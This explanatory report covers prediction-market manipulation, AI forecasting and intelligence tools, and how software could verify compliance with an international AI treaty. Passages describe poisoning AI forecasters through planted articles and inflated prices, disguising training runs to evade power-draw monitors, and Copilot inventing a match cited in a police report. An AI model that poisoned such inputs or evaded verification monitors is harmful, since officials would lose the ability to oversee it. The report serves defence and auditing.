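Some trading in prediction markets is fake, which matters because officials might reasonably trust a price more when a lot of money has changed hands. In a wash trade, the same person, or a group working together, is on both sides, so volume rises while nobody's position changes. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for Polymarket accounts that keep closing their positions and trade mainly with other accounts that do the same. By this test, nearly 25% of all trading from November 2022 to October 2025 looked like wash trading, with a peak of almost 60% in December 2024. The share was 45% in sports markets and 12% in politics.

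These are estimates because nobody can prove who controls each account. The likely motive was financial rather than political, since traders hoped Polymarket would reward active accounts with free tokens. Wash trades add no information, but they make a thin market look like the judgment of a large crowd. They can also push a question up Polymarket's home page, which ranks markets by the past day's volume.

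### Bets on secrets

In April 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, with betting on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid that he allegedly took part in. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* puts his profit at more than $400,000. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that he allegedly staked $33,000. That implies an average price of about 8 cents for contracts that paid $1, so other traders thought the capture unlikely. The same month, the Associated Press found that a group of new accounts had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on a US-Iran ceasefire (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

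Employees of technology companies have similar opportunities. Hively (2026), in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, describes a case against a Google employee who allegedly used company data to place bets. Staff at an AI developer know release dates and test results before the public does and could trade on both.

An insider's trades make a market's forecast more accurate, but this may not benefit the government whose secret is being traded on. If the price on a raid jumps the night before, the target can see it as easily as an allied intelligence service can. A state could also fake this pattern by using new accounts to place sudden, confident bets on an operation it has no plans to carry out. No such case is public, but analysts who have learned to look for insiders would be especially vulnerable to this deception.

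### Changing the event

The clearest evidence of traders changing an outcome for profit comes from Bitcoin. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over a five-minute window. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found that after the launch, net trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the resulting price change disappeared within another ten seconds, which would not happen if the trades had reflected real news.

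One study classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In these windows, a side that the market had given a 90–100% chance lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. The study also identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million in the windows classified as manipulated and broke even in the rest.

On 7 August, Polymarket stopped settling the contract on a single moment's price, and it soon moved to an average over the last 60 seconds. The late trading largely disappeared. Over the 79 days before the switch, 921 accounts identified in the same way made $7.4 million, and over the next 79 days they made $8,000. The drop in profits is weaker evidence than it looks because Dai and colleagues chose the accounts for their profits, and some of the accounts had just been lucky. The drop in late trading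 does not have this problem and is good evidence that averaging worked.

Many questions about AI policy depend on something that one person can easily change, rather than on a price that moves every second. For example, if a contract is about whether a company will release a model by 31 March, an employee who can delay the launch by a day can decide the outcome.

### Corrupting the source

Some traders have targeted the people and documents that settle bets. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, wrote that gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he changed a report on where an Iranian missile had landed. The report affected a Polymarket contract. In November 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank whose maps of Ukraine many people treat as authoritative, admitted that someone had made an unauthorised edit to its map.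 The edit showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad around the time a Polymarket contract on the town was due to settle.

Disputes also arise without any tampering. When users challenge an outcome, Polymarket can leave it to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. In July 2025, token holders decided that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not worn a suit, although many news reports had described his outfit at a NATO summit as one. These voters may hold contracts on the outcome they are judging.

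A prediction market can mislead officials well before its deadline if traders expect the judge who settles it to be biased. They will bet on the judge's decision, so the price drifts away from the probability of the event itself. The same could happen with questions about AI, which are often settled using a company's own report, a leaderboard or a small panel of experts.

### What regulators have done

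American law already requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, reaffirmed that this covers event contracts. The commission also brought its first insider trading case over event contracts, against Van Dyke, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). The White House warned its staff in April not to trade on private information.

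Platforms have also acted, partly under the congressional pressure described in ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Polymarket referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department. In October, Kalshi examined a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). In Stephanie's *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (2026), the chief executive argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders. Transparency helps most when a platform knows who its customers are. Polymarket's trades are public, but the site did not verify users' identities when Sirolly and colleagues studied it.

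The law is still unsettled, and federal regulators and the states disagree about who should oversee prediction markets. Jury selection in Van Dyke's trial began on 7 December 2026 (ABC News, *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets*, 2026). The court will have to address whether prediction market contracts are "swaps", a category of derivative that the CFTC regulates (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026). If they are not, some of the government's legal tools may not apply.

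Even a conviction would mainly deter people whom American police can arrest. It would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service trading through anonymous accounts.

### Gaming the indicators

Forecasts about AI rely heavily on benchmark scores, which companies can raise without improving the model, for example by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have put the highest score about two standard errors above their true level, or 20 points if the standard error were 10 points.

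Developers can also inflate test scores by training on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. In January 2025, it acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to most of the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them, and Epoch withheld some problems so that it could check.

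Company disclosures are easier to manipulate, because the company chooses what to count. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October. If staff had also given them easier tasks, with a 90% success rate, and these made up a quarter of the total, the figure would have been 57% with no improvement in the agents. If a law imposed duties on any company whose agents passed 50%, the company would instead have an incentive to lower the figure. Staff could keep the easiest tasks for themselves, and automation would appear to officials to level off when the law took effect.

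Anyone who can run a website can add false stories to the news text that forecasting tools search. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of sites called Pravda about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later tested other questions and found that this happened much less often, and mainly on subjects that few reliable sites covered. This suggests that forecasts on well-reported events such as elections are less vulnerable than forecasts on obscure questions, such as those about an undeclared data centre, where a few planted articles could be most of what a search returns.

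### How an AI forecaster inherits the error

ForecastBench results suggest that many AI forecasters stay close to the market prices they see. Suppose a system would forecast 20% on its own but gives the market price 70% of the weight. If an attacker pushes the price from 20% to 50%, the system's forecast rises to 41%. An official who consults both then sees two sources that roughly agree, although both reflect the same trade.

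Hiding the market price from an AI model does not fully protect its forecasts from manipulation, because news articles quote prices. A system that searched for news about the 2004 election would have found reports that Bush's price had collapsed on TradeSports. If traders then consult AI forecasts that rely on the manipulated price, the forecasts appear to support it independently, and traders have less reason to correct it.

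Running a model several times protects against mistakes that differ between runs, but a false price or a planted article can affect every run. If only some runs find the planted text, the final forecast depends heavily on how the software combines them. Suppose four runs give 20% and a fifth, which found a fake announcement, gives 98%. The median is 20%, the plain average is 36%, and averaging the log-odds gives 42%. The log-odds method is therefore the easiest of the three to attack, although it did slightly better in Murphy's tests.

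### Which defences work

Deeper markets are harder to move, but depth costs money. The amount of money needed to move the price by five points at a given moment, which an agency can work out from a platform's list of current offers, is a better measure of depth than trading volume. Agencies can also use an average price over several days. The 44-point crash of 2004 lasted about three minutes, so it would have changed a 24-hour average by around a tenth of a point. Averaging does not protect against small price changes like those Rasooly and Rozzi caused, which lasted for months.

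Using several sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose a human panel forecasts 20%, a manipulated market 50%, and an AI that can see the market price 45%. An agency that takes the median gets 45%. If the AI had not seen the price and had forecast 22%, the median would have been 22%. AI systems have usually been less accurate without the price, so an agency could run the same system with and without it and watch for a sudden gap between the two forecasts. Such a gap might mean that traders have information the AI lacks or that someone is manipulating the market, and either would be worth an analyst's review.

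Panels of scored human forecasters have no market price to manipulate, so an attacker would have to influence the forecasters themselves. Using the panel's median limits the effect of corrupting a few of them. Suppose ten forecasters give probabilities between 15% and 25%, with a median of 20%. If an attacker bribes the two lowest to say 50%, the median might rise to about 21.5%, while the average would rise from 20% to about 27%. Scoring also discourages forecasters from taking bribes, because a false forecast damages a record that took years to build. However, panels are expensive, and their members read the same news and often the same market prices as everyone else. A few known experts are also easier to threaten than a crowd, so an agency might keep their names private.

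A forecasting panel can also protect a market from manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi found that prices were harder to move when Metaculus had the same question, presumably because traders could check them against the Metaculus forecast. An agency that published its panel's forecast on a thinly traded question might make the market more reliable at little extra cost.

Audits are the main defence against corrupted sources and gamed indicators. For an important question, the agency can name a second source in the rules, save dated copies of both, and ask whether anyone involved in the decision holds contracts on that question. For benchmarks, it can rely on outside testers with unpublished questions, as Epoch did in part. For company figures, it needs the list of tasks behind a reported percentage, which companies do not currently have to provide.

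AI forecasters need a different kind of audit, in which a tester adds invented articles to a copy of the search results, reruns the system and measures how far the forecast moves. Developers already check for leaked information in a similar way. But published tests of AI forecasters have concentrated on accuracy, and none of the leading systems seems to have a public score for resistance to planted text. An agency could require such a score before buying a system, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

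## How good are AI tools at intelligence analysis and early warning?

Forecasting tools answer questions that someone has already written, but much of an intelligence analyst's work comes before that, in finding out what is happening now and noticing what has changed. AI tools are good at sorting large amounts of material, and statistical models are fairly good at estimating where armed violence will continue. There is much less evidence that either can weigh conflicting explanations or warn of a crisis in a place that has been peaceful.

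### From raw material to a warning

| Step | What a tool does | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting, translating and sorting | Gathers documents and picks out the relevant ones | Measured on texts that people have labelled |
| Fusing sources | Links text, images and other data about the same event | A few uses in the field, with partial figures |
| Testing rival explanations | Looks for evidence for and against each one | Demonstrations |
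| Judging | Gives a probability | Measured on questions that resolve |
| Warning | Flags a rising risk before anyone asks | Measured for armed conflict, rarely for anything else |

Sorting is the easiest step to test, because people can label a sample of documents by hand and count the tool's mistakes. In 2022, ConfliBERT, a language model trained on texts about political violence, classified such texts better than a general model of the same type. But these tests cover only the documents a tool receives. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that news-based records of conflict give locations and death tolls accurately enough for forecasting, but nobody can say with confidence what share of violence never reaches the news.

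The best-known example of fusing sources is Raven Sentry, which the US military used in Afghanistan to predict Taliban attacks. The Economist reported in 2024 that when the tool rated an attack likely, one followed about 70% of the time. Human analysts were similarly accurate but much slower. The 70% figure does not count the attacks the tool missed. There is even less evidence about Rhombus Power, a company whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because one correct prediction without a list of false alarms could be luck.

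REASON, a programme that IARPA launched in 2023, aims to help analysts test rival explanations. According to Bokhari's student policy memo, *LLMs to Fill the Void*, the software points analysts to evidence they have overlooked, including evidence against their view, and shows where each competing explanation is weak. IARPA could measure the benefit by giving the tool to only some analysts and having judges grade all the reports without knowing who had used it. No results from such a test seem to be public.

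### The 2025 study of strategic warning

Strategic warning means telling leaders about a major threat early enough for them to act. The fullest public study of AI for this purpose is *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation that promotes American competitiveness in AI, and a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It is based on a review of three years of literature, a look at commercial tools, and interviews with British and American officials, academics and suppliers, and it includes no original test.

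They concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises or their consequences. The tools they found fell into three groups: some give countries a risk score for the next year or two, some forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, months ahead, and some predict where something will happen within days or weeks. A weakness of the risk scores is that they can repeat what most policymakers already know, such as that Denmark is stable and Niger is unstable.

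One of the two main difficulties Balakrishnan and colleagues identified is that the data is scarce and inconsistent. Weather forecasters have rich records, and even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, but coups and invasions are rare and differ greatly from one another. Most existing collections hold a few dozen cases, while the interviewees wanted tens of thousands, each with its conditions, trends and triggers. History may not contain that many usable cases. They propose adding synthetic cases, but these would reflect their designers' assumptions about how wars start.

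The other difficulty is modelling the decisions of individuals. A leader may act on impulse or hide a plan from close advisers. A crisis can also start with someone no agency had reason to watch, such as the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. The study therefore recommends using AI to track the conditions that make a crisis more likely, and to quickly assess what might follow after a shock. It proposes building up to this in three phases.

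| Phase | Work | Staff | Start-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect and standardise data | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2 | Run many specialised models and have analysts compare their outputs | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| 3 | Build one simulation of all the main causes of conflict | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

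These are rough analogies that Balakrishnan and colleagues took from a 2019 Congressional Budget Office analysis of the cost of new military space organisations, assuming that a warning organisation would need similar staff and offices. Training a very large model for the third phase could cost far more.

The study's general conclusion still seems right, but AI forecasting has improved a lot since then. In 2026, a team of bots roughly matched Metaculus's Pros on a set of questions that included many about leaders' decisions. A forecaster can give a useful probability that a leader will act without a model of the leader's mind. It is harder to anticipate events that nobody has thought to write a question about.

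### How a conflict-warning model works

Conflict-warning models, which predict violence statistically from records of past events, have the best public record of any tool that gives warnings unprompted. One of the most prominent is VIEWS, run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. VIEWS also organises contests for other researchers, and the model by Mittermaier and colleagues was entered in one.

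Their model divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. For each square and month, it predicts how many people will die in fighting that involves at least one government. Its inputs are the square's history of violence, its geography, natural resources, population, climate and vegetation, and some economic data. It makes each forecast in two steps:

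1. A classifier estimates the chance that anyone will die in the square that month.
2. A second model, trained only on squares and months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if there were any.

The software then generates 1,000 possible outcomes. If the chance of any deaths is 5%, it draws 50 from the second model and sets the other 950 to zero. This lets officials see a small chance of a massacre that a single best guess of zero would hide.

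The contest scored forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the distance between that number and the actual value. The table compares the model's forecasts for each year, made from data up to the previous October, with those from three simple rules.

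| Year | Model | Last recorded month repeats | No deaths anywhere | Past year in the square and its neighbours repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.386 | 0.144 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.970 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.457 | 1.138 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 9.750 | 0.224 | 0.250 |

The model easily beat a simple rule that predicts the last recorded month's deaths for every future month. That rule failed badly in 2023, probably because the last recorded month was October 2022, when fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region was intense. A truce followed in November, but the rule still predicted October's death toll for every month of 2023.

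Mittermaier and colleagues' model scored only 1% to 12% better than a forecast of no deaths anywhere. This is partly because deaths are rare: fewer than 0.4% of squares record any in an average month. Suppose a square has a 10% chance of ten deaths and otherwise has none. Forecasting no deaths gives an average CRPS of 1.0 (lower is better), and forecasting the exact odds gives 0.9. So even perfect knowledge of the risk would improve the score by only 10%. The team's simulations support this explanation, and the model did clearly better than the simple rules in countries that had some violence that year.

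Simple rules still do surprisingly well. In the contest's live round, teams forecast deaths for July 2024 to June 2025 in advance. PRIO reported in February 2025 that a benchmark made from past months' death tolls was ahead of every team, for both countries and squares. Mittermaier and colleagues' models finished first among the entries for squares, but that ranking does not show that they overtook the benchmark. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* that their newer model predicts deaths one to twelve months ahead much better than VIEWS's own forecasts.

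### Why new wars are harder to predict than old ones

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models in an earlier VIEWS contest predicted changes in the number of deaths less well than a rule that always predicted no change. The models were particularly bad at predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

Wars in peaceful places are hard to forecast mainly because the most useful input is recent violence, which those places lack. Poverty, terrain and weak institutions raise the risk of war, but they change slowly and look much the same ten years before a war as one month before it. Iacus and colleagues found that these factors added little to short-range forecasts once a model had recent data on violence and its spread from nearby areas. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) sorted conflicts into three types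 using standard background data and found that a conflict's type did not help predict its size.

Models do better at identifying dangerous places than at saying when violence will occur. They also tend to spread the risk around existing fighting. In an example from *The geometry of conflict* (2026), VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares at the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, but only seven squares had that many. Mittermaier and colleagues' model made the opposite error in Cameroon, giving a square near the Nigerian border less than a 1% chance of deaths before significant violence broke out there.

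New wars are rare, which also makes warnings of them hard to use. Suppose 150 countries are at peace and three of them will be at war within a year. A system that catches two of the three and wrongly flags 10% of the rest issues about 17 warnings, of which 15 are false, and a foreign ministry might stop reading them. For wars already under way, the previous year's list of the deadliest countries is a good first forecast. VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024, according to ReliefWeb (2025), but a fair test would compare that result with simply reusing the 2023 list.

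Tests of language models can avoid this problem by leaving out new wars. The main test in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) is to forecast whether deaths over the next two weeks will exceed the usual two-week level by 30% in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. This happened in 21% of the 310 cases, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 79% of the time, and accuracy alone would still be a poor measure. All five countries already had serious fighting, so a good result would be evidence that a model can predict escalation, not outbreaks.

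### Who uses these tools

American intelligence agencies use AI widely for reading and summarising. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies used Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises unclassified and commercially available material. The CIA has also tried to use AI to help analysts anticipate foreign leaders' decisions. But Balakrishnan and colleagues found that, as of April 2025, humans still did most strategic warning work and agencies had not adopted AI for it on a large scale.

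Foreign and defence ministries use conflict-warning models. The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, partly for internal planning, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders. PRIO rarely learns how they use the forecasts because the subject is politically sensitive, so it cannot tell whether a forecast has ever changed a decision. It names one exception, a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts into the rules for releasing money before a food crisis, so that their use would not depend on officials remembering to consult them.

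Better figures exist for strategic foresight, the practice of exploring several possible futures to prepare for them. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), produced with the OECD, surveyed 167 practitioners from 55 countries in mid-2025. Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those, 69% used it to analyse or group trends (a little under half of all respondents), 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for emerging issues.

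Saving time was the most common benefit, named by 39% of users, while 7% named better quality or scope. In the survey, the estimated gain in speed was 10–15% for the majority, who use AI for simple research tasks. Only 53% of public-sector respondents thought they had the skills to use AI in foresight, against 93% in the private sector, and confidentiality rules kept some government staff from using the tools freely. The respondents came from the organisers' professional networks, so the share of government planners who use AI may be lower than in the survey.

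### Invented facts and first explanations

In January 2026, the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England admitted to Parliament that an intelligence report had cited a football match that never took place, an error generated by Microsoft's Copilot. The report had supported a decision to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Anyone who looked up the fixture could have caught the error, but apparently nobody did before the decision. A wrong account of why a foreign leader moved troops would be much harder to catch, because there is no comparable record to check.

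Fluent text can also make a weak judgement look certain. In 2024, the models tested on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, consistently stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. Newer models make fewer factual errors, but an agency would still have to measure whether the judgements a tool calls "very likely" turn out to be true as often as that phrase implies.

Analysts may also stop at the first explanation a machine offers. Horowitz and Kahn studied a related habit, over-reliance on AI, by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. Over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, so trained analysts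 may behave differently. The finding could still matter for intelligence agencies, because many are introducing AI to staff who know a little about it.

According to the strategic-warning study, the models in its second phase need not be accurate as long as they provoke thought. That is reasonable if an analyst sees several models that disagree. But if there is only one, or if they all run on the same underlying model, an inaccurate but plausible answer is likely to narrow the analyst's thinking.

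A simple safeguard is to have analysts write down their own explanation and probability before they see the tool's. The analysts in Stastny and Lehner's study did this before reading written reports, and their forecasts were more accurate after they had read the reports. Recording the initial judgement also lets the agency check whether the tool helps. It may slow the loss of skill that some practitioners fear. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us* (2025) describes this concern as a temptation to hand judgement over to algorithms. However, this safeguard takes time, which is the main thing users hope to save.

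### Watching companies that hold the evidence

Officials who want early warning about AI would like to know when a developer has built a dangerous capability, lost control of an agent or let a model be stolen. Conflict-warning models are a poor template for this because there is far less data on AI developers. Mittermaier and colleagues tuned their conflict model on almost 4.4 million records, each covering one map square for one month, and fewer than about 17,500 of these included deaths. Ten leading AI developers over four years would provide only 480 company-months, and there is no independent count of serious failures to train a model on.

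A failure inside an AI company may leave no public trace unless the company chooses to disclose it, whereas outsiders can usually record a battle even when both armies would prefer secrecy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer had a serious failure this year. If developers disclose half of such failures, a year without a disclosure lowers the chance to about 5%. If they disclose one in ten, it lowers the chance only to about 9%. An AI tool that reads every public document would treat the lack of disclosures as reassuring unless it also had the disclosure rate, which nobody outside the companies knows.

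A lack of inside information also limits tools that test rival explanations. Suppose a company postpones a model's release by two months. It may have found a dangerous ability, run short of chips, or decided to wait for a competitor's launch. A good tool could list all three explanations and search for clues in job advertisements, interviews and suppliers' accounts. But a clue that is equally likely under each explanation gives no reason to prefer any of them. The evidence that would distinguish between the explanations, such as test results and internal schedules, is inside the company.

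The ability to collect and sort information transfers much better to AI governance. AI developers publish more safety policies, technical reports on new models, research papers and job advertisements than a small government team can read closely. A tool could compare each new version of a safety policy with the last and flag any commitment that has been removed. An agency could test this by planting known changes in old documents and counting how many the tool finds. Outsiders can also find evidence of chip purchases and data centres, though it reveals more about a developer's resources than about what its models can do.

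The study's other recommended use, working out what might follow a shock, also transfers well to AI governance, because a shock is at least partly public once it has happened. When the US restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, for example, a tool could have helped officials in other countries list which services would fail, what other developers might do and which of their own options they would lose first.

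For early warning, governments probably need better access to information more than better software. Balakrishnan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about conflict, putting data collection ahead of building models. Intelligence agencies can try to obtain information about foreign developers secretly. But US agencies face strict legal limits on spying on American companies, so the government depends on reporting duties, outside testers and employees who are free to speak.

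## Could automated data processing verify an international agreement on AI?

An international agreement could give governments some of the evidence that AI companies now keep to themselves, because the parties would have to declare their data centres, chips and large training runs. Software could then check these declarations against other records. This would work best for large data centres, and much less well for small sites and AI research that needs few chips. If cheating is rare, most alarms from any single kind of evidence would be false.

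### What an agreement could limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips do. The ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

An agreement could also limit chips, data centres or the use of AI to do AI research. Each of these leaves different evidence, and whistleblowers could report violations of any of the limits.

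| Limit on | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Rhythm of power use, traffic between chips, logs of computing work | Most of it requires equipment or access at the site |
| AI chips | Factory output, sales and shipping records, a registry of locations | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the agreement |
| Data centres | Cooling equipment, heat, substations, electricity use, building permits | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
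| Automated AI research | Logs of what AI agents did, accounts from staff | It needs few chips, so it leaves little physical trace |

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes verification methods that rely heavily on people, including international search warrants and secure channels for whistleblowers. It does so because data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

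The ceiling on training determines how small a site the verifier has to find. Researchers measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If 10,000 of these chips manage 40% of full speed, they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month:

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

A site with 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. The larger site draws about 10 MW of electricity and is usually visible in satellite images, while the smaller one draws about 1 MW and usually is not. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be much harder to enforce than one of 10²⁵. There is pressure to lower the ceiling, however, because the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

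### From raw data to an inspection

A verification system would probably work in seven steps:

1. Each party declares its sites, the number and type of chips at each, and its planned training runs.
2. The verifier collects its own data, such as satellite and thermal images, utility records, chip makers' sales, readings from meters at the sites, and tips.
3. Software matches each record to a site. This can be difficult, since a shipment may go to a subsidiary with another name and one electricity bill may cover several buildings.
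4. Software calculates what each record should show if the declaration is true. A site that declares 5,000 H100s should draw about 5 MW, so a reading of 9 MW leaves 4 MW to explain.
5. Software scores the gap by how often honest sites show one that large, and flags the site if the score passes a threshold.
6. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a factory on the same power line, and puts questions to the operator.
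7. If no explanation holds up, inspectors visit. They can count chips, check serial numbers and rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the result in the operator's logs.

Chip records are a good place to start because few companies make the hardware. TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Records of past sales are already fairly informative. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owner. They think more research could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But a chip's owner may be known when its location is not, and the sites that Epoch AI had identified housed only 15% of the chips.

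Power meters at the site could show whether the chips are training AI. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for this rhythm in the power use of a whole facility. The rhythm's frequency drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the software tracks it with a method borrowed from sonar. From five minutes of simulated readings, the software detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other machinery with a similar cycle also triggers it.

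In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used real measurements, though only from one Nvidia H200 chip. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not processed before. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, so the test was far from the scale of a frontier training run. Both studies found that operators can lower the detection rate by disguising their training, but this slows the training or requires extra computing.

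Power use can also limit how much hidden work is possible. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) starts from the fact that every operation uses energy, so a site's total energy use limits how much computing it can do. This limit may be loose at a large site. If a site draws 100 MW and its declared work accounts for 90 MW, give or take 5, the unexplained 5 to 15 MW could run 5,000 to 15,000 H100s, and 15,000 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks.

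### Ten violators among 10,000 sites

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 sites, of which 10 are breaking the rules. Its software detects 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. On average, it will flag 9.9 violators and 99.9 of the 9,990 compliant sites, so only about one in eleven of its roughly 110 flags will be correct.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 H100s.

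A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that whatever causes a false alarm in the first does not make one more likely in the second. The table shows the results when the verifier follows up only on sites that both signals flag.

| Evidence | Violators flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
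| Plus an independent signal, equally good | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Plus an independent signal with 90% detection and 10% false alarms | 8.9 | 10.0 | 47% |
| Plus an equally good signal that repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 9.8 | 30.7 | 24% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of electricity day and night and needs heavy cooling, so it could trigger a false alarm in both satellite images and utility records. Chip sales would be a better second signal here, because mines don't usually buy AI chips. Requiring two signals also means missing violators that only one of them detects, as the third row shows.

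Continuous monitoring increases the number of false alarms. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate in each would produce about three a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues combine a day of readings to reduce the rate to 0.1% per run. If that rate applied to every site every day, 10,000 sites would still produce about ten false alarms a day, or more than 3,600 a year.

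The number of flags is also weak evidence of whether anyone is cheating. With no violators, the software would flag about 100 sites instead of 110, and the total varies by about 10 in either direction by chance.

Searching for undeclared sites is far harder than monitoring declared ones, because the verifier has to consider ordinary buildings too. If 10 hidden data centres sit among a million buildings, software that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would flag about 10,000, and only about one in a thousand of those would be a hidden data centre.

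### What nuclear monitoring has achieved

The closest precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force but has a working network of monitoring stations. The stations record vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the sea and the air. Software at a data centre in Vienna combines detections from several stations into a list of likely events, which analysts then correct.

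The organisation has measured how well this works. Between July 2018 and July 2019, the software then in use found about 70% of the events in the analysts' final list, and 56% of its entries were not on that list. Some of those entries were real events too small to qualify. A newer machine-learning program, NET-VISA, found 86% of the final events in the same data, so it missed less than half as many, but 53% of its entries were still not on the list.

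Analysts use NET-VISA to suggest events that the main software missed. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of recorded events rose by about 4.6% after analysts started using it this way. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (Ali and Alamneh) finds that about 17% of the events in the final list come from analysts' searches for missed events, including events that NET-VISA suggested.

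Most of the events found this way have magnitudes below 4. The automatic software detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, in 2006, which measured 4.1. The system is therefore much better at its main purpose than the 70% figure suggests, though its performance on smaller explosions is less certain.

The network also detects earthquakes regularly. Analysts recorded more than 42,000 events in 2013 alone, so the organisation can keep measuring what its software misses. An AI agreement could include a similar test of how many declared training runs the meters detect when the software isn't told where to look. This would show how well the system detects honest operators, who are easier to detect than those who are hiding.

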